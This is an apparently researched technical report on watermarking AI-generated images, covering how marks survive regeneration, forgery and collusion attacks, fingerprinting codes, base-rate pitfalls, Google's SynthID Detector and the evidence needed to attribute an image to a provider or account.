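The generator always adds some fresh noise, so even the least-distorting pass changes the image. The largest possible β is σ<sub>U</sub>/σ. In a numerical example, Jeon, Lee and Lim set the generator's noise variance to 1, the latent variance to 4 and the key rate to 2. The largest β<sup>2</sup> is then 0.8, and the mean squared change per value in the least-distorting pass is 1.06, about a fifth of the output's variance.

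| Passes through the generator | Capacity in bits per value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.06 |

After many passes, each additional pass removes about a fifth of the remaining capacity. A design that needs 0.5 bits per value survives one pass, and one that needs 0.1 survives seven. If the attacker ignores the image and generates a new one from the context alone, β is zero and so is the capacity.

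For a single pass, the formula gives the capacity against the worst attack within a given distortion limit, as long as the attacker uses the same generator and keeps its output statistics. The figures for several passes apply only to this sequence of attacks, and a better-chosen sequence might remove more.

The result also describes one Gaussian value at a time, with variances chosen for illustration. If 16,384 independent values behaved like the example, about 1,000 bits would survive ten passes. Yet the stronger regeneration in Beheshti and Xu's test destroyed nearly half of the 32-bit messages. Practical codes fall short of capacity, and a real image model mixes its latent values, makes errors in the backward run and may change the content slightly. The formula shows how repeated passes erode a mark, but a designer can't use it to choose how many bits to embed.

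The key rate is unrealistic too. Two bits for each of 16,384 values would require a 32,768-bit key. Real schemes stretch a short key, such as the 256-bit keys in sign clamping, into a long random-looking sequence. This sequence is good enough against observers with limited computing power, but the theory requires the statistics to match exactly.

### Does the mark survive a different generator?

An attacker can regenerate an image with any model, so the most important case to test is a model unrelated to the one that produced the watermarked image. Neither Jeon, Lee and Lim's theory nor Pandit's test covers this case. The sign-clamping test covers only closely related models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, which compress images in the same way. *CLaW* doesn't name the regenerating model, so it can't settle whether a watermark survives regeneration by an unrelated one.

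*WARP* has the most relevant evidence for seed-based marks. Gaussian Shading's published code runs on Stable Diffusion, so the marked images very probably came from a different generator than FLUX. The mark was often still detected after regeneration. But the metric can count a 256-bit message as detected even when 97 bits are wrong, so the result does not show that a verifier could have read a user's identity.

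A model that turns a still image into a video also regenerates the image. *WaTeRFlow* (Jeong, In and colleagues, 2025) trained a post-hoc mark using one fast video model as part of training, then read the mark from videos made by two others, SVD-XT and CogVideoX. With SVD-XT, bit accuracy was 97% on the first frame and averaged 85% across the frames. Two earlier 100-bit marks, VINE and Robust-Wide, averaged 74% and 63%.

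With ideal error correction, those accuracies would leave about 17 bits of payload for VINE and 5 for Robust-Wide in a typical frame. At 85% bit accuracy, Jeong and colleagues' mark could carry about 0.39 payload bits per embedded bit, so a 30-bit account number would need at least 77 embedded bits. A post-hoc mark can thus keep part of its message through a model that wasn't used in its training, if that training included a similar kind of change. Video frames are an imperfect substitute for regenerated stills because the first frame stays close to the original and later ones add movement.

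These results give detection rates, bit accuracy or the share of messages recovered, but do not include how often the wrong source is named after regeneration. If the provider draws its codewords at random, the limit *NP*<sub>1</sub> on the chance of a wrong match still applies, so a verifier with a strict threshold should usually name no source when regeneration has erased the message.

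## Testing against attackers who adapt to remove or forge a mark

An attacker can choose which bits of a mark to damage, whereas compression and cropping damage them indiscriminately. An attacker can also copy another account's mark. The chance of success depends on what the attacker knows and has access to.

| What the attacker has | Earlier calculation that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm and embedder of a keyless mark | False-alarm rate | The attacker can write any registered codeword |
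| The decoder | Bit error rates measured on ordinary edits | The attacker can search for small changes that flip many bits |
| Unlimited queries to a detector | Error rates per image | The attacker can retry and keep only the successes |
| One marked image and a similar generator | Limit on chance misattribution | The decoded string now depends on the victim's codeword |
| Many images with the same mark | Error rates that assume secret patterns | The part that repeats stands out from the pictures |
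| Differently marked copies of one picture | Correction guaranteed by codeword distance | The attacker can put errors exactly where the codewords differ |

Knowing the algorithm of a keyed scheme should not be enough to defeat the mark, as the capacity calculated for Cohen and Lapidoth's attacker showed. Keyless marks lack this protection, and Abud and colleagues found that applying the same keyless mark a second time usually overwrites the first.

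### Why a low false-alarm rate does not limit forgery

The binomial formula gives the chance that a string unrelated to the register happens to match one of its codewords. When a forger copies a string from Carol's picture, the match with her codeword is not due to chance, so the limit *NP*<sub>1</sub> does not apply.

*PP-Mark* (2026) describes an attack that copied marks from single reference images onto unrelated pictures, tested on 100 fixed pairs. With a detection threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of unmarked images, the detector accepted 92% to 97% of the forgeries for Tree-Ring, a seed-based mark without a payload, and all of them for Gaussian Shading. The attack did not use the key or any knowledge of how the mark worked, but it used the same model as the provider (Stable Diffusion 2.1), which probably made forgery easier.

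Making a mark undetectable without the key does not solve the problem either. *Reject and Report* points out that an attacker can forge an undetectable mark using only one marked image and a substitute model, and proposes a watermark whose detector is meant to recognise forgeries.

If the matching threshold allows some wrong bits so that a genuine mark still matches after compression, a forgery with some wrong bits can also pass.

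*Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) tests forgery of StegaStamp, a learned watermark. The attacker groups traces of the marks without being told which images share an account. For a baseline version of StegaStamp, the forged marks on everyday photographs had 65% of their bits right, or 79% when the attacker knew which images shared an account. For another version, 99% of the bits were right in both cases.

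With a 100-bit codeword, forgeries that match 79% of the bits would on average pass the threshold of 74 matches for an account chosen in advance, but not the threshold of 87 for a search of 100 million accounts. Forgeries that match 99% would pass both. A provider therefore has to measure how often its verifier accepts forgeries at the threshold it uses, because the false-alarm rate doesn't measure this.

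### Why encrypting the message is not enough

Gaussian Shading encrypts the bits that set the signs of the starting noise, and PRC makes its codewords look random. Gesny and Giboulot argue in *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* that the signs themselves need protection, not just their meaning. Anyone who estimates the starting noise of Carol's picture can see the signs and reuse them in a new picture without knowing what they mean. The provider's decoder will then decrypt them to Carol's identifier.

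In Gesny and Giboulot's threat model, the provider has one permanent key and gives each account its own message. The attacker knows the rest of the system and has some of Carol's images. Gesny and Giboulot reject a separate key for each account because the decoder would need the account's identity to choose the key. But a decoder can try every key. Beheshti and Xu's sign-clamping decoder estimates the starting noise once, then reads 317 values with each account's key. Each key it tries adds another chance of a false match, as in any search of a register.

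Gesny and Giboulot measure security by the number of marked images an attacker needs before an estimate of the key works better than a random guess. They divide this number by *L*, the number of values in the latent, to get the security ratio η. The ratio is 1/*L* for Gaussian Shading and PRC, because one image is enough.

Their own scheme, Secure Seed-Based watermarking (SSB), hides where the codeword is carried as well as what it means. The key is a secret set of directions in the latent, each combining many latent values, and SSB writes one bit along each direction. It divides the possible values along a direction into cells of width Δ that alternately represent one and zero, much like the allowed values in QIM. A second setting, δ, keeps the embedded values near the middle of each cell to leave a margin for noise.

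An attacker with enough images could look for directions in which the values vary more or less than they should. Ordinary starting noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If the embedded values have a standard deviation σ, and the codeword has α bits for each latent value, then

$$\eta = \left(\frac{1-\sigma\sqrt{\alpha}}{1-\sigma}\right)^2.$$

With very wide cells, SSB uses only the sign along each secret direction, and σ is about 0.60. If the codeword has half as many bits as the latent has values, η is about 2.1, so an attacker would need about 17,000 images for Sana, an image generator whose latent has 8,192 values. With Δ = 1.6 and δ = 0, σ is almost exactly 1, and the attacker would find nothing unusual with this analysis, however many images they had. Gesny and Giboulot call this perfect security.

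They also want each account's starting noise to stay close to the generator's normal noise. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Their formula gives about 1.25 per codeword bit when SSB uses only signs and 0.10 in the perfect-security setting, so the secure setting also stays closer to the generator's normal noise.

The tradeoff is lower capacity under heavy noise. Gesny and Giboulot measured how much noise ordinary edits add to the estimated latent. The capacities below follow from their measurements and error model.

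| Generator and edit | Noise variance | Capacity per embedded bit, signs only | Capacity per embedded bit, perfect-security setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sana, no edit | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Sana, JPEG quality 50 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Z-Image, no edit | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Z-Image, JPEG quality 50 | 1.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

On Sana, the secure setting carries more bits than the sign-only version until compression is fairly strong. On Z-Image, the secure setting loses nine tenths of its capacity after JPEG compression at quality 50, but an ideal code could still carry about 4,800 bits because Z-Image has 262,144 latent values. Capacity therefore depends as much on the generator as on the watermark.

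The "perfect" security applies only to an attacker who studies how much the values vary. Carol's codeword is the same in all her images, so the average of her starting noise is slightly off zero, and a different analysis might exploit that. The threat model also assumes that nobody can reuse Carol's entire starting noise, because the provider never uses a seed twice. But the attack in *PP-Mark* runs on the attacker's own model, which the provider doesn't control, and copying all of the starting noise would also copy the contents of the secret directions.

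### When more than half the encoded bits change

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves that no detector can both withstand changes to about half the encoded bits and keep false alarms rare, whatever the key or the amount of redundancy. An attacker who replaces every encoded bit with a random one changes about half of them and leaves a random string unrelated to the mark. A detector robust enough to report a mark in that string would also report marks in random strings that never carried one.

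Under the theorem, a binary watermark cannot keep false alarms rare and also withstand independent changes to more than half its bits. If each symbol has *q* possible values, the limit is 1 − 1/*q* of the symbols. Tolerating more false alarms barely helps, since a detector that flags half of random strings would still miss about half the marks damaged in this way. The limit is tight, because Francati and colleagues construct a code that works at any rate of independent changes below it.

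A watermark can survive an edit that changes more than half its bits. If an edit flipped every bit, as a photographic negative does in Pautov and colleagues' scheme, the decoder could flip them back. The theorem applies to a detector that must withstand every attack of a given strength, including one that makes the bits random. The capacity formula already showed that no message survives a 50% error rate. The theorem shows that the detector also can't tell whether there was a mark.

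Francati and colleagues tested PRC on images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to see whether real edits come near the limit. Noise, blur and colour changes flipped at most 26% of the signs in the latent. JPEG compression at 15% quality, which visibly spoiled the picture, flipped 32%. But cropping off a thin border and resizing the picture to its original size flipped close to half, and the decoder failed in all of the more than 1,000 cases.

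This shows that removal may take no skill, key or access to the detector. It is weaker evidence that the mark's information is gone. A crop moves the mark rather than replacing it with random bits, as the theorem's attacker does, so a decoder that could realign the picture might still read it. In the example the paper examines closely, 48.07% of 16,384 signs had flipped. Chance would give 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If the errors were independent, an ideal code could still carry about 18 bits at that error rate.

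### Several accounts with copies of the same picture

Suppose an image library sells one picture to Bob and Carol and marks each copy with the buyer's codeword. If they compare copies, every difference comes from the mark. If their codewords differ in *d* positions and they mix the copies evenly, the mixed copy's mark differs from each codeword in about *d*/2 positions, which is more errors than the code's minimum distance guarantees it can correct.

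Larger groups can average their copies. If each averaged bit follows the majority of five random codewords, each colluder still agrees with the result in 68.75% of positions, compared with 50% for an innocent account. Whether this gap is enough to identify the colluders depends on the length of the codeword.

| Codeword length | Expected matches for each of five colluders | Matches needed for 100 million accounts |
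|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 69 | 87 |
| 256 bits | 176 | 189 |
| 1,024 bits | 704 | 635 |

*Beyond Bit Matching* (Nurlanov, Weißberg and Bernard, 2026) tested collusion, in which several users average their differently marked copies of the same photograph. With five colluders, none of the nine learned or classical marks with 30 to 100 bits ever identified all five. The 1,024-bit Chunky Seal identified exactly the right five from a register of a million accounts in 92% of trials, but with ten colluders its success rate fell to 0.2%.

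Their own system, VectorMark, represents each account as a direction in a 1,024-dimensional space, with any two directions nearly at right angles. The decoder extracts a direction from the image and scores how closely it agrees with each account's, where 1 is perfect agreement. If *K* colluders average their copies, each colluder should score about 1/√*K* (0.32 for ten colluders), while innocent accounts should score near zero.

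In a register of a million accounts, VectorMark identified exactly the right ten colluders in 98% of trials and named at least one innocent account in 1.1%. It recovered the full group in 52% of trials with 15 colluders and in under 1% with 20. Much of the gain comes from keeping the decoder's scores instead of rounding them to bits. In a controlled comparison on the same images, rounding reduced exact identification of ten colluders from 97% to 62%. Keeping the scores also raised Chunky Seal's success rate from 0.2% to 44%.

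The 1.1% is close to the 1% that Nurlanov and colleagues allowed, but far above one in a million. Averaging is also a fairly mild attack. When colluders who knew the design but not the keys tried to estimate and subtract the mark, exact identification of ten colluders fell to 70% with the image at 37.7 dB and to 8% at 34.0 dB.

Colluders can do even better by choosing their bits to mislead the decoder. With a code of fair random bits, five colluders can reduce each member's agreement to 37.5%, below the 50% expected of a stranger. Tardos codes, introduced in 2003, protect against any such strategy under the *marking assumption* that colluders can't detect or change a position where all their codewords have the same bit.

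For each position, the provider draws a secret probability *p*, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each account a one with that probability. Most accounts then have the same bit at most positions, so colluders can tamper with fewer of them. When a copy leaks, the provider scores every account against it, and a match on a rare bit adds more points than a match on a common one. If *p* is 0.1 and the copy has a one, an account with a one gains 3 points and an account with a zero loses a third of a point. If the copy has a zero, an account with a one loses 3 points and an account with a zero gains a third of a point.

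Over ℓ positions, an innocent account's score averages zero, with a standard deviation of √ℓ. A large coalition of *c* members gains at least about 2ℓ/π points in total, or 2ℓ/(π*c*) each on average. With *n* accounts and a permitted chance ε of accusing anyone innocent, the threshold has to be about √(2 ln(*n*/ε)) standard deviations. Setting the two equal gives

$$\ell = \frac{\pi^2}{2}\,c^2\ln\frac{n}{\varepsilon}.$$

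The length grows with the square of the number of colluders because each member's share of the score shrinks as the group grows. The constant here is π²/2, about 4.93, but the proof for small groups needs a larger one. Tardos' original constant was 100. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) reduced it to 23.79 for any group of two or more. The table assumes 100 million accounts and a one-in-a-million chance of accusing an innocent one.

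| Code | Constant | Bits for five colluders |
|---|---|---|
| Tardos' original | 100 | 80,600 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger | 23.79 | 19,200 |
| The same, if the provider accepts missing half of all coalitions | 10.89 | 8,800 |
| The same, limit for large coalitions | 4.93 | 4,000, not proved for five |
| Lower bound for any code, large coalitions | 2 | 1,600, not proved for five |

Codes designed for small groups can have constants below 5. The lower bound of 2 comes from later work that Laarhoven and de Weger (2013) cite in *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited*. *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* (2014) describes a scoring rule that reaches this bound for large groups. Even 1,600 bits, with no allowance for compression errors, is more than Chunky Seal embeds. A Tardos code is designed to catch at least one colluder, whereas Nurlanov and colleagues counted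 a trial as a success only if they caught every colluder.

Most generated images don't come in copies that differ only in their marks. Two people who enter the same prompt normally get different images, because the generator starts from different noise. With a seed-based mark, two accounts never receive the same picture with different marks, because different codewords require different noise.

Colluders can get differently marked copies of the same picture when a provider adds post-hoc marks to one finished picture for several accounts, as the image library does. They can also get them if a service lets people repeat a generation with the same prompt and seed, or marks an uploaded photograph separately for each person who submits it. One person with five accounts counts as five colluders. If a provider draws a new identifier at every download, a single account could collect all the copies.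 The provider can prevent this by marking the picture once for each account and storing the result.

### What the defences cost

Secret carriers reduce capacity, as SSB's losses on Z-Image show. Sign clamping embeds unusually large values that an attacker might recognise, so Beheshti and Xu hide their positions by adding decoys of the same size. These decoys also reduce capacity, because they carry no message and take up positions that could have held more bits.

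Adversarial training, in which the networks practise against simulated attacks, usually costs image quality. In short training runs, Nurlanov and colleagues raised the rate at which VectorMark caught all of 20 colluders from 23% to 65% by training it on averaged copies. The PSNR fell from 37.9 to 33.0 dB, which means three times the squared change. Because capacity under strong noise is nearly proportional to that change, restoring the original quality could cost about two thirds of the bits. Robustness can also help a forger, which is the warning in the title of *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*

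Limiting queries to the detector makes forgery harder without using any of the image's capacity for watermark bits. Without a limit, someone who submits a million unrelated pictures to a detector with a false-alarm rate of one in a million has a 63% chance of finding one that passes. Offsetting a million blind attempts would take about 20 more check bits. If the detector also reports how close each attempt came, the attacker can improve step by step, so a public tool should return as little detail as possible. Providers can't keep the detector private, because the EU Code and California's law both require them to offer a checking tool.

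Query limits also don't stop attackers who don't need the detector. *Watermarks in the Sand*, an earlier paper described by Francati and colleagues, proves that an attacker can eventually erase any watermark by making small random changes and keeping those that preserve quality. The proof assumes that the attacker can reliably make such changes and judge the results.

Binding the payload to the picture is meant to expose marks copied from another picture. Beheshti and Xu's anti-forgery mode embeds a 16-bit perceptual hash, a fingerprint that changes little when someone compresses or brightens the picture. The decoder recalculates the hash from the picture it receives and reports a forgery if more than four bits differ from the embedded hash.

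The system stores each of the 16 bits eight times, so they take 128 of the 317 positions. That leaves room for three copies of each bit in the account's codeword instead of five. If an edit made the decoder misread 20% of positions, simple majority vote and ordinary error correction would recover the account number from 84% of images with five copies, but from only 35% with three.

Beheshti and Xu copied marks from 50 source images onto ten other pictures each, and the hash caught 441 of the 500 forgeries (88.2%). In the 59 that passed, the source and target pictures looked alike. If hashes were random, about one unrelated picture in 26 would pass, so an attacker who can choose the target doesn't need a sophisticated method. Beheshti and Xu also found that a targeted change in brightness defeats the hash with little visible effect.

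The false-rejection rate is less certain. All 50 unedited originals passed, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Beheshti and Xu do not report how often the hash rejects originals after ordinary edits, although a verifier is most likely to see pictures edited this way.

That figure is for a second version, which replaces the hash with features from CLIP, a neural network that represents what a picture shows. This version caught 1,210 of 1,225 transplanted marks (98.8%) and resisted the brightness attack. But it also rejected 3.8% of edited originals, and 9.4% after JPEG compression at quality 25. Each of these rejections labels a genuine mark a forgery, which would let the account holder who made the picture deny making it.

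A provider with a database can keep the fingerprint in the image's record instead, which leaves all the embedded bits for the identifier. The provider would still have to choose between accepting marks forged onto similar pictures and rejecting edited originals.

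## Deciding what may be said about an image's source

If a verifier names an account for one unmarked image in a million, and a provider runs it on a collection that includes a billion unmarked images, it will name the wrong account about 1,000 times. The chance that a name from this search is correct depends on how many correct names the search also produces.

### Base rates

The base rate is the share of checked images that really carry a mark. In the table, the pool contains a billion unmarked images and a varying number of marked ones. The verifier names the right account for 90% of the marked images.

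| Marked images in the pool | Correct names | Wrong names | Share of names that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9 million | 1,000 | 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 1,000 | 98.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

(Misattribution at the same rate of one in a million would add at most ten wrong names.)

The verifier and its threshold are the same in every row. The verifier has a one-in-a-million chance of naming an account when it checks an unmarked image. Readers can easily mistake this figure for the chance that a named account had nothing to do with the picture, which is 53% when the pool contains 1,000 marked images.

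For a single image, the calculation uses odds:

$$\text{odds after the match} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{right name} \mid \text{marked})}{P(\text{any name} \mid \text{unmarked})}.$$

Here the fraction is 0.9 divided by 0.000001, or 900,000. If about one image in a million carries a mark, the odds after a match are 0.9 to 1, or again a probability of 47%.

A stricter threshold produces fewer wrong names but misses more marked images. If the false-attribution rate were one in 100 million, the billion unmarked images would produce only ten wrong names, and 99% of the names from the pool with 1,000 marked images would be correct. With 100-bit codewords and 100 million accounts, achieving that rate requires 90 matching bits instead of 87. In the earlier example where an edit flips 7.7% of the bits, the stricter threshold would reduce the share of marked images that still match the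 right account from 98% to 85%.

Checking only images that are already suspect can help more. Suppose a newsroom checks 10,000 pictures that its staff already suspect, and half of them carry a mark. The verifier names the right account for 4,500, and the expected number of wrong names is about 0.01. But the suspicion has to come from something other than the watermark, such as an implausible shadow or an anonymous uploader. If the newsroom ran the detector on a billion pictures and treated only the flagged ones as suspect, the figures in the first table would apply again.

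Forgery causes many more false attributions than chance does. If 1% of the marks in the newsroom's pictures are forged and the verifier reads them as reliably as genuine ones, it will name 45 innocent accounts.

### Separating detection from the payload

In SynthID-Image, the decoder gives one score for the presence of a mark and a separate score for each payload bit. A service that only needs to label AI-generated pictures can use the first score and ignore the payload.

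Gowal and colleagues tested how much the separate detection score helps. They used SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, which puts a 136-bit payload in an image of 512 by 512 pixels. Under the harshest combinations of edits, the detection score missed about 2% of the marks, while counting the matching payload bits missed about 8%. Counting matches also requires a known payload to compare with, which someone who finds a picture online usually doesn't have.

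The payload lets one watermarking system serve many sources. When Google supplies SynthID to other companies, the payload has to distinguish between them. It can also distinguish between generative models or individual users. A payload that identifies only a model or a company doesn't identify the person who typed the prompt, even if the decoder reads every bit correctly.

#### When the system abstains

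Gowal and colleagues avoid the binomial formula because decoded bits do not behave like fair coins. They compare an image's detection score with the scores of images whose status they know. With *n* unmarked images in the comparison set, the *p*-value for "this image is unmarked" is

$$\rho_0 = \frac{1 + \text{number of unmarked images that score at least as high}}{n+1}.$$

If four of 9,999 unmarked images score at least as high as the suspect picture, the *p*-value is (4 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.0005. A verifier that allows a false-positive rate of 0.1% can then reject the hypothesis that the picture is unmarked. A second *p*-value, calculated from marked images, is used to test whether the score is implausibly low for a marked picture.

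The verifier reports a mark when it can reject "unmarked" but not "marked", and no mark when it can reject "marked" but not "unmarked". Otherwise it abstains. Abstaining lets it limit false alarms and missed marks at the same time, which a single threshold can't do if the scores of marked and unmarked images overlap.

The method needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but the comparison images have to resemble the ones people will check. With *n* unmarked comparison images, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a false-positive rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 of them. Like any false-alarm rate, a *p*-value doesn't account for how common unmarked images are among those checked, so a value of 0.0005 does not mean there is a 0.05% chance that the picture is unmarked.

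Gowal and colleagues describe a similar test for the payload. It combines the scores for all the bits to decide whether a given payload could be the original. After heavy editing, several payloads may pass, and the verifier should then abstain. The number that pass is often a good indication of how much someone has altered the image.

#### Tests at a 0.1% false-positive rate

The published accuracy figures are for SynthID-O. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 kinds of edit to 10,000 photographs, first at random strengths and then at the most severe setting for each edit. They used one threshold for all the edits, chosen so that the detector flagged 0.1% of unmarked images on average under the severe edits.

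| SynthID-O | Random strengths | Most severe settings | Most severe combinations of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked images detected | 99.98% | 99.72% | 98.06% |
| Payload bits read correctly | 99.59% | 98.07% | 89.46% |

The next best method detected 90.62% of the marked images at random strengths and 83.37% at the most severe settings.

These detection rates are excellent, but a false-positive rate of 0.1% is far too high for a search of the whole web, where a billion unmarked images would produce a million false detections. The test's 10,000 photographs are also too few to measure how the detector would perform at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

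Reading the payload is less reliable than detecting the mark. The payload had no error correction. If errors were independent and equally common in every image, all 136 bits would be right in 57% of images at random edit strengths and 7% at the most severe settings. The true shares are probably higher, because the errors concentrate in the hardest edits. Under the severe combinations of edits, an ideal code could still carry about 70 bits, which is more than enough for an account number. A provider could therefore use the payload to identify accounts, but only if it used about half the bits for redundancy.

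#### Which attackers the design is meant to stop

Gowal and colleagues consider attackers who want to remove a mark, forge one, alter a payload, copy the model or extract a secret key. Some can only query the service, while others have the model's weights. Because Google keeps SynthID-Image private, the main goal is to make query-only attacks require too many resources to run at scale. The designers accept that a determined attacker with the weights may succeed. They tested the mark against weak, readily available regeneration models, and made it depend on the image's content so that it is harder to transfer to another image.

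The risks depend on who has access to the original images and the decoder. A company that marks its own images through the service has both versions of each, which makes attacks easier. If Google published the decoder, marks would become especially easy to remove, but forgery would be the greater concern. Gowal and colleagues suggest catching forgeries with stored fingerprints. But storing fingerprints is expensive and false matches increase as the database grows, so a provider may keep them only for a limited time, after which an old image might have a readable payload that nobody can confirm.

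### Google's public detector

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public in October 2026. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president at Google DeepMind, describes it as a platform for checking whether content came from Google AI or its partners' tools (Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). According to Google's list, reproduced by Kitson (2026) in *Google's AI content detector now available to the public*, it covers Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow. The detector is broader than the earlier checkers in the Gemini app, which recognises only Google's marks, and on OpenAI's website, which recognises only OpenAI's (Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*).

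SynthID Detector can identify the company whose AI made a file. A screenshot in GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026) shows the result "This media was made with Google AI" for a video. This single example, which has Google's own watermark, doesn't establish that the site names each partner company as clearly. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) describes only two possible results, "watermark detected" and "watermark not detected", and neither identifies an account.

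Users have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. The site sets daily limits and bans bulk checking by software. Rijo adds that the site keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours. An attacker may still be able to test many forgeries, because OpenAI has offered developers automated access to its own verification tool since July 2026.

Google and its partners have now marked more than 180 billion images and videos, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). PPC Land gives earlier totals of more than 10 billion items in May 2025 and more than 100 billion images and videos a year later. Marking on this scale raises the base rate for an ordinary check, so a picture that someone chooses to check has a fair chance of carrying a mark.

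Kitson reports that Google's verification features in Search, the Gemini app and Chrome already handle over a million requests a day. If none of those images were watermarked, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false detections a day, and a rate of one in a million would produce about one. Google has not published the rate for the public site. According to its FAQ, as quoted by Rijo, the detector flags unwatermarked content in very rare cases.

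### What a negative result leaves open

"Watermark not detected" is not evidence that a picture is a photograph. The picture may come from a model whose maker doesn't use SynthID or hadn't adopted it when the picture was made. Heavy editing may have destroyed the mark, or the picture may never have had one. Google's designers can choose not to mark nearly uniform images, and *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Google's help page for the Gemini app, mentions pictures with too little detail and edits too small to carry a detectable mark.

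Suppose 60 of 100 suspect pictures are AI-generated, and 20 of those come from companies the detector covers. If the detector finds 18 of the 20 marks, it returns a negative result for the other 82 pictures, of which 42 are AI-generated. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated only from 60% to 51%.

A missing mark is better evidence that a picture did not come from a particular company. In the same example, the chance that a picture came from a covered company falls from 20% to about 2%. Still, Google's help page overstates this evidence by telling users that a missing mark means Google AI did not create or edit the picture. The FAQ for the public site is worded more carefully and says that a modified picture may have lost its mark.

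A positive result doesn't show that the scene is invented, because the watermark may cover a whole generated picture or only an edit to a real photograph.

### From a mark to a name

A verifier should ask first whether the image carries a mark, then which provider it came from, and then which account, stopping at the last statement the evidence supports.

| Statement | Evidence needed | If the evidence is missing |
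|---|---|---|
| The picture carries a mark | A detection score above a threshold set on unmarked pictures of the same kind | Report "not found" or "undecided" |
| A particular provider's system made or edited it | A mark or payload that only this provider uses, and a second piece of evidence if anyone disputes the claim | Report only whose mark it appears to be |
| A particular account requested it | A match that meets the threshold for the whole register, no other account that also passes, and a service log of the request | Name only the provider |
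| A particular person made it | Evidence of who was using the account at the time | Name nobody |

Before running the detector, the verifier should find the best available copy of the image and record the detector's version and threshold. Trying several copies and keeping the one that matches raises the false-alarm rate, as does lowering the threshold after seeing the score.

The mark alone is usually enough for an automatic label such as "made with AI", because a mistake does limited harm and the provider can correct it. Stronger evidence is needed when someone disputes the label on a news photograph, or when a false claim would damage a company. The FAQ for Google's detector advises people to collect more than one data point before they decide.

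A signed manifest still attached to the file is good second evidence for the provider, if the signature is valid and the manifest belongs to this picture. A manifest the verifier found by looking up the watermark's identifier is not independent evidence, because it relies on the same reading of the mark. If no manifest survives, a second watermark with a different key and method can support the claim. For example, a provider could combine a seed-based mark with a post-hoc one, so that a forger would have to copy both. Abud and colleagues found that adding a post-hoc mark hardly affects marks made during generation.

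A claim about an account should be checked against the service log, even when a manifest or a second mark is available. The log should show that the account requested a picture at a plausible time, and the stored output or its fingerprint should match the picture in question. This check greatly reduces chance errors. In the pool with 900 correct names and 1,000 wrong ones, if the log confirmed every correct name and one wrong name in 1,000, 900 correct names and about one wrong name would remain. A weak fingerprint would help less. If one unrelated picture in 26 matched, as with the 16-bit hash in the sign-clamping system, about 38 wrong names would remain, and 96% of the remaining names would be correct.

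The calculation assumes that a wrong match is no more likely than any other picture to pass the second check. A forger can violate this assumption by choosing a target that resembles the victim's picture. If the stored output differs from the suspect picture in the part that matters, such as a face or a caption, the provider can say only that the account made something similar.

The verifier should abstain if two accounts pass, the checksum fails, the fingerprint doesn't match, or the picture is of a kind not used to set the threshold. It should also abstain from naming an account if the provider kept no logs, which the EU Code allows. The verifier should report an abstention as "undecided", not as "no watermark".

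Confirming the account behind an image does not establish who was using it. Colleagues may share the account, someone may have stolen the password, or it may belong to a company that passes on requests from its own customers. Sign-in records and the requests from that session can help identify the user. They don't show who later posted the picture or added a false caption, because the watermark dates from when the picture was made.
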